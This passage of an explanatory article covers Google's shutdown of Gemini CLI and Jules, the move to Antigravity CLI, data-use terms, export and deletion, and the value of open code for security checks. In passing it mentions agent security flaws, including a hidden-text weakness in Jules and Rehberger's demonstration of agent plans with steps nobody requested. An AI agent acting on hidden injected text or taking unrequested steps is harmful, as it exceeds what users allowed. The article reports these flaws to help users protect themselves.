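People who lost access may also still have Gemini CLI on their computers. The workspace trust flaws lay in how it handled a folder's settings, which it does on the user's own machine. Starting an old copy in a stranger's project might therefore still be dangerous, even though it can no longer sign in. In its shutdown notice, Google does not advise former users to update or remove the program. The notice's three questions and answers cover business subscriptions, migration and where to get support for Antigravity CLI.

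### What changed for people who moved

Google acknowledged that Antigravity CLI would lack "1:1 feature parity" at first but said it had kept the most critical features. It named Agent Skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work), hooks (scripts that run at set points while the agent works), subagents and extensions. The list does not include the sandbox, workspace trust or the policy engine. Antigravity has its own safeguards, including the strict mode that Pillar Security tested, but a user who had set up an allow list in Gemini CLI could not tell from this list whether it would carry over.

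Antigravity CLI also lets several agents work in the background while the user does something else in the terminal. In this respect it is closer to Jules than to Gemini CLI. Approval prompts probably become less reliable, since a person who gets questions from several agents knows less about what each one is doing.

The data-use terms are different too. In a copy of the Antigravity terms that a Linux package collection held in May 2026, Google wrote that its "employees and contractors may access, view, review and use Interactions" (presumably prompts and the agent's responses), and that users could change this preference in the settings. Former Gemini CLI users with free accounts had already accepted something similar. But Google had promised Jules users not to train on their private repositories, and the Antigravity clause has no exception for private code. Google may offer businesses other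 terms, and it may revise the clause as it brings Jules's functions into Antigravity. Until it does, a Jules user would need to check that setting before opening the same private project in Antigravity.

### The end of Jules

Google announced on 29 October 2026, in a post from Jules's account on X, that it would gradually shut down the agent. Europa Press reproduced the opening of the post in English, and 凤凰网's *推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules* (2026) published the whole statement in Chinese. Google described Jules as an experiment in how asynchronous coding agents could help developers "ship faster", and said that what people built with it had directly shaped several Google products. Google said it was turning its attention to Antigravity, a unified product, and working to bring those lessons into it. Antigravity would offer both remote background tasks and a development environment built around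 agents.

"Experiment" was a fair description of Jules in December 2024, but it fit less well after August 2025, when Google took Jules out of beta and began selling paid plans. The help pages, which Google never updated, may have reflected its view of the product better than the August announcement did.

It isn't clear that Jules failed with users. Amplifying's *Jules*, a profile of the agent, counted about a million pieces of public work on GitHub attributed to it by 9 June 2026 and ranked it fourth among 40 agents. That count is a weak measure of quality, and scheduled tasks can produce many small changes. Зайонц (2026), in *Google закриває AI-агента Jules менш ніж за два роки після запуску*, suggested competition from Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as a possible reason for the closure. Google did not mention its competitors.

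#### The date when Jules becomes read-only

Google's statement on X contains no dates. The only specific date comes from Зайонц, who was relaying a TechRadar report. He wrote that users can continue their current sessions until 11 November 2027, after which they can view existing projects but not work on them.

The year in the reported deadline of 11 November 2027 is doubtful. That deadline would give people 378 days to finish current sessions, whereas Google gave personal users of Gemini CLI 30 days to leave. A deadline of 11 November 2026 would have come 13 days after the announcement, which is abrupt but plausible for a period meant only for finishing work already under way. The article also dates Jules's launch to 2025, although Google announced it in 2024. Google may still have intended the longer period, to accommodate teams that depend on scheduled tasks. But its statement does not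 settle the matter, so anyone with unfinished work in Jules has good reason to assume the earlier date is correct.

#### Exporting and deleting data

Зайонц reported that Google had added a way to download a local copy of a user's data. The copy contains:

- account settings and connected repositories
- environment variables and setup scripts
- scheduled tasks
- saved information about the user's work
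- every session, with its prompts, plans, full activity logs and code patches

The Jules FAQ left open how long Google kept prompts and logs. The list partly resolves this, because an export of every session suggests that Google kept them until the user deleted the task.

Someone who exports the old plans and logs can now check them for steps that nobody requested, like those in Rehberger's demonstration. But with keys and private code in it, the exported file may be the most sensitive one in a developer's downloads folder. Зайонц does not specify whether the export includes the variables' values or only their names.

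Neither the statement on X nor Зайонц's article covers deletion. A read-only service may not let users delete tasks, so people who want theirs gone would be safer exporting them and then deleting them before the deadline. They would also need to withdraw Jules's access to their code. Google said in the FAQ that users control this in their GitHub settings, where the agent is listed among the applications as "Google Labs Jules". Any key they ever gave Jules would be worth replacing as well.

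### What outsiders can still check

Gemini CLI's code was public, and outsiders used it to settle several questions that Google's documents left open. Agent Safehouse's list of the folders in the sandbox container came from the code. The public change history was just as useful, because outsiders could see when Google had added or deleted a warning in its documents.

Reports at the launch of Antigravity CLI described its code as closed. Google directs people who need support to a GitHub repository for the product, but a repository can hold bug reports without holding any source code. Google wrote the new program in Go, and developers usually distribute Go programs as machine code. Analysing machine code takes specialist skill and much more time than reading source code.

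Publishing the terminal program's code would not show everything about how the agent works either. Google, as quoted by 9to5Google, describes Antigravity as including a "powerful server-side harness", meaning the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its work. If part of the harness runs on Google's servers, Google can change how the agent behaves without releasing a new version, and outsiders could not detect the change by comparing copies of the program on a laptop. Even with Gemini CLI, nobody outside Google could check what happened to a prompt after it left the user's computer.

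How much users have lost depends on how much the open code protected them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Several people independently found the faulty command check within a month of Gemini CLI's release, which is the best argument for openness. But the program ignored its allow list under `--yolo` until April 2026, even though the code for this was public throughout. Outsiders can also test closed-source tools, as the reports on Jules and Antigravity showed.

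Open source code was more useful for checking Google's descriptions than for finding flaws. A user who doubted a sentence in the sandbox guide could check the code or ask a colleague to. With Antigravity CLI, a user has to run experiments or trust the documentation. Repairs are also harder to confirm, because an outsider can repeat the original attack and see it fail but cannot easily tell whether Google fixed the cause or blocked only that example.

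Gemini CLI's licence allows anyone to repair the code and publish their own version, even if Google stops maintaining it. Such a version would need an API key, because under the May 2026 copy of the Antigravity terms, users who reach the service through other companies' software are in breach and can lose their accounts.

### What the old documents tell the remaining users

Google's help pages for Gemini CLI were still online in August 2026 because business customers needed them. Google replaced the privacy notice for personal accounts with a shutdown notice. In it, Google clearly states who lost access but does not mention known flaws or link to the April advisory.

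A company that keeps Gemini CLI can find the April flaws in the advisory and the CVE records, but only the record that Google corrected in September shows that one of them also affected people who never ran automated jobs. These notices don't cover the flaws that Tracebit and xplo1t-sec reported, but current versions should contain the fixes. Mindgard's finding about trusted folders has more lasting importance, because Google chose not to change that behaviour.

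Jules users have less information. The FAQ had no list of known issues three months before the closure announcement, and Google is unlikely to fix the hidden-text weakness specifically for Jules when it is closing the product. Until Jules stops running tasks, its users have to rely on the precautions that Rehberger recommended in August 2025.
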